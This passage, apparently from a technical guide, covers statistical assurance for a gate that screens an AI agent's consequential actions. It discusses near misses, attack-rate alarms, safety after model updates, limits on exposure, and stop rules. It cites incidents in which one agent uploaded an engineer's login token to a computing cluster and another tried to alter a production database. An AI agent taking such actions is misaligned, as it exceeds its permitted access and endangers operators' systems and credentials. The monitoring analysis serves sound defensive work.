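**Near misses** give earlier warning than disasters. If the gate meets its limit of 1 in 1,000, it accepts a real harmful proposal about once in 100 years. If staff catch an accepted one in the first year, just before it deletes a database, either the company has been very unlucky or the gate is worse than the company believed. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes cases of one agent uploading an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and another trying to change the structure of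 a production database.

Near misses are less useful for estimating how rare actual harm is. *Assessing safety critical systems from operational testing*, a study of autonomous vehicles, warns against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over. Disengagements could become rarer because the vehicle has improved, or because drivers trust it more and intervene less.

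The operator also needs alarms for changes in how many harmful proposals arrive, because the budget depends on that number. The company expects to block about ten a year. If it sets an alarm to go off at five blocks in one month, chance alone will trigger it about once in 50 years. If an attacker raises the rate to ten a month, the alarm has a 97% chance of going off in the first month. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far, which can rise before any failure. An operator could do this for a gate by rerunning a sample of blocked proposals and recording how often the gate accepts them.

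### After an update

The calculations based on past operation assume that the system stays the same. If the company replaces the model behind its gate every two months, it never has more than two months of evidence about the current version. The developer's record of safe updates gives only limited assurance about the next one. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, if nothing else is known, ten successes in ten attempts justify only an 11 in 12 chance that the next attempt succeeds.

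Repairs after a failure carry the same risk. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix could do. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work which found that keeping the old record, including the failure, and assuming the fix changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count from zero after the fix.

When only the gate changes, the company can keep most of its evidence by running the old and new versions together and accepting a proposal only if both approve. The pair cannot accept anything the old gate would have blocked, so its false acceptance rate is no higher than the old gate's. If each version blocks 0.4% of harmless proposals, the pair blocks at most 0.8%. When the agent changes, the company has to repeat its tests with the new agent's proposals even if it runs both gates, because the new agent may make different harmful proposals, and more of them.

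### Limiting exposure and deciding when to stop

While evidence accumulates, the company can limit how many consequential decisions the gate handles. Suppose it has good reason to be 90% confident that the system has no dangerous fault, and accepts a 1% risk of failure in the next stage. By the formula for conservative Bayesian inference, that stage can include about 29% as many decisions as the gate has already handled without a failure. After 10,000 consequential decisions without a failure, the company could allow 2,900 more before reviewing the evidence again. People would have to approve any others.

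The company should decide in advance which events will make it stop the system and who has the authority to restart it, because after an incident, people who want the system back can usually find a reason to call the incident exceptional. The table gives possible rules for the running example. The middle column assumes that harmful proposals are accidents and that the gate's false acceptance rate is exactly 10⁻³.

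| Event | How often it would happen by chance | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The gate accepts a real harmful proposal, even if it does no damage | Once in 100 years | Suspend consequential actions until a person finds the cause |
| The gate accepts ten or more of a year's 3,650 planted tests | Less than once in 200 years | Suspend consequential actions, then repair and retest the gate |
| The gate blocks five real harmful proposals in a month | Once in 50 years | Assume an attack, and require human approval until staff find the source |
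| The developer updates the gate's model | At every update | Run the old and new gates together until the new one passes the tests |
| The developer updates the agent's model | At every update | Return to a small number of decisions and repeat the tests |
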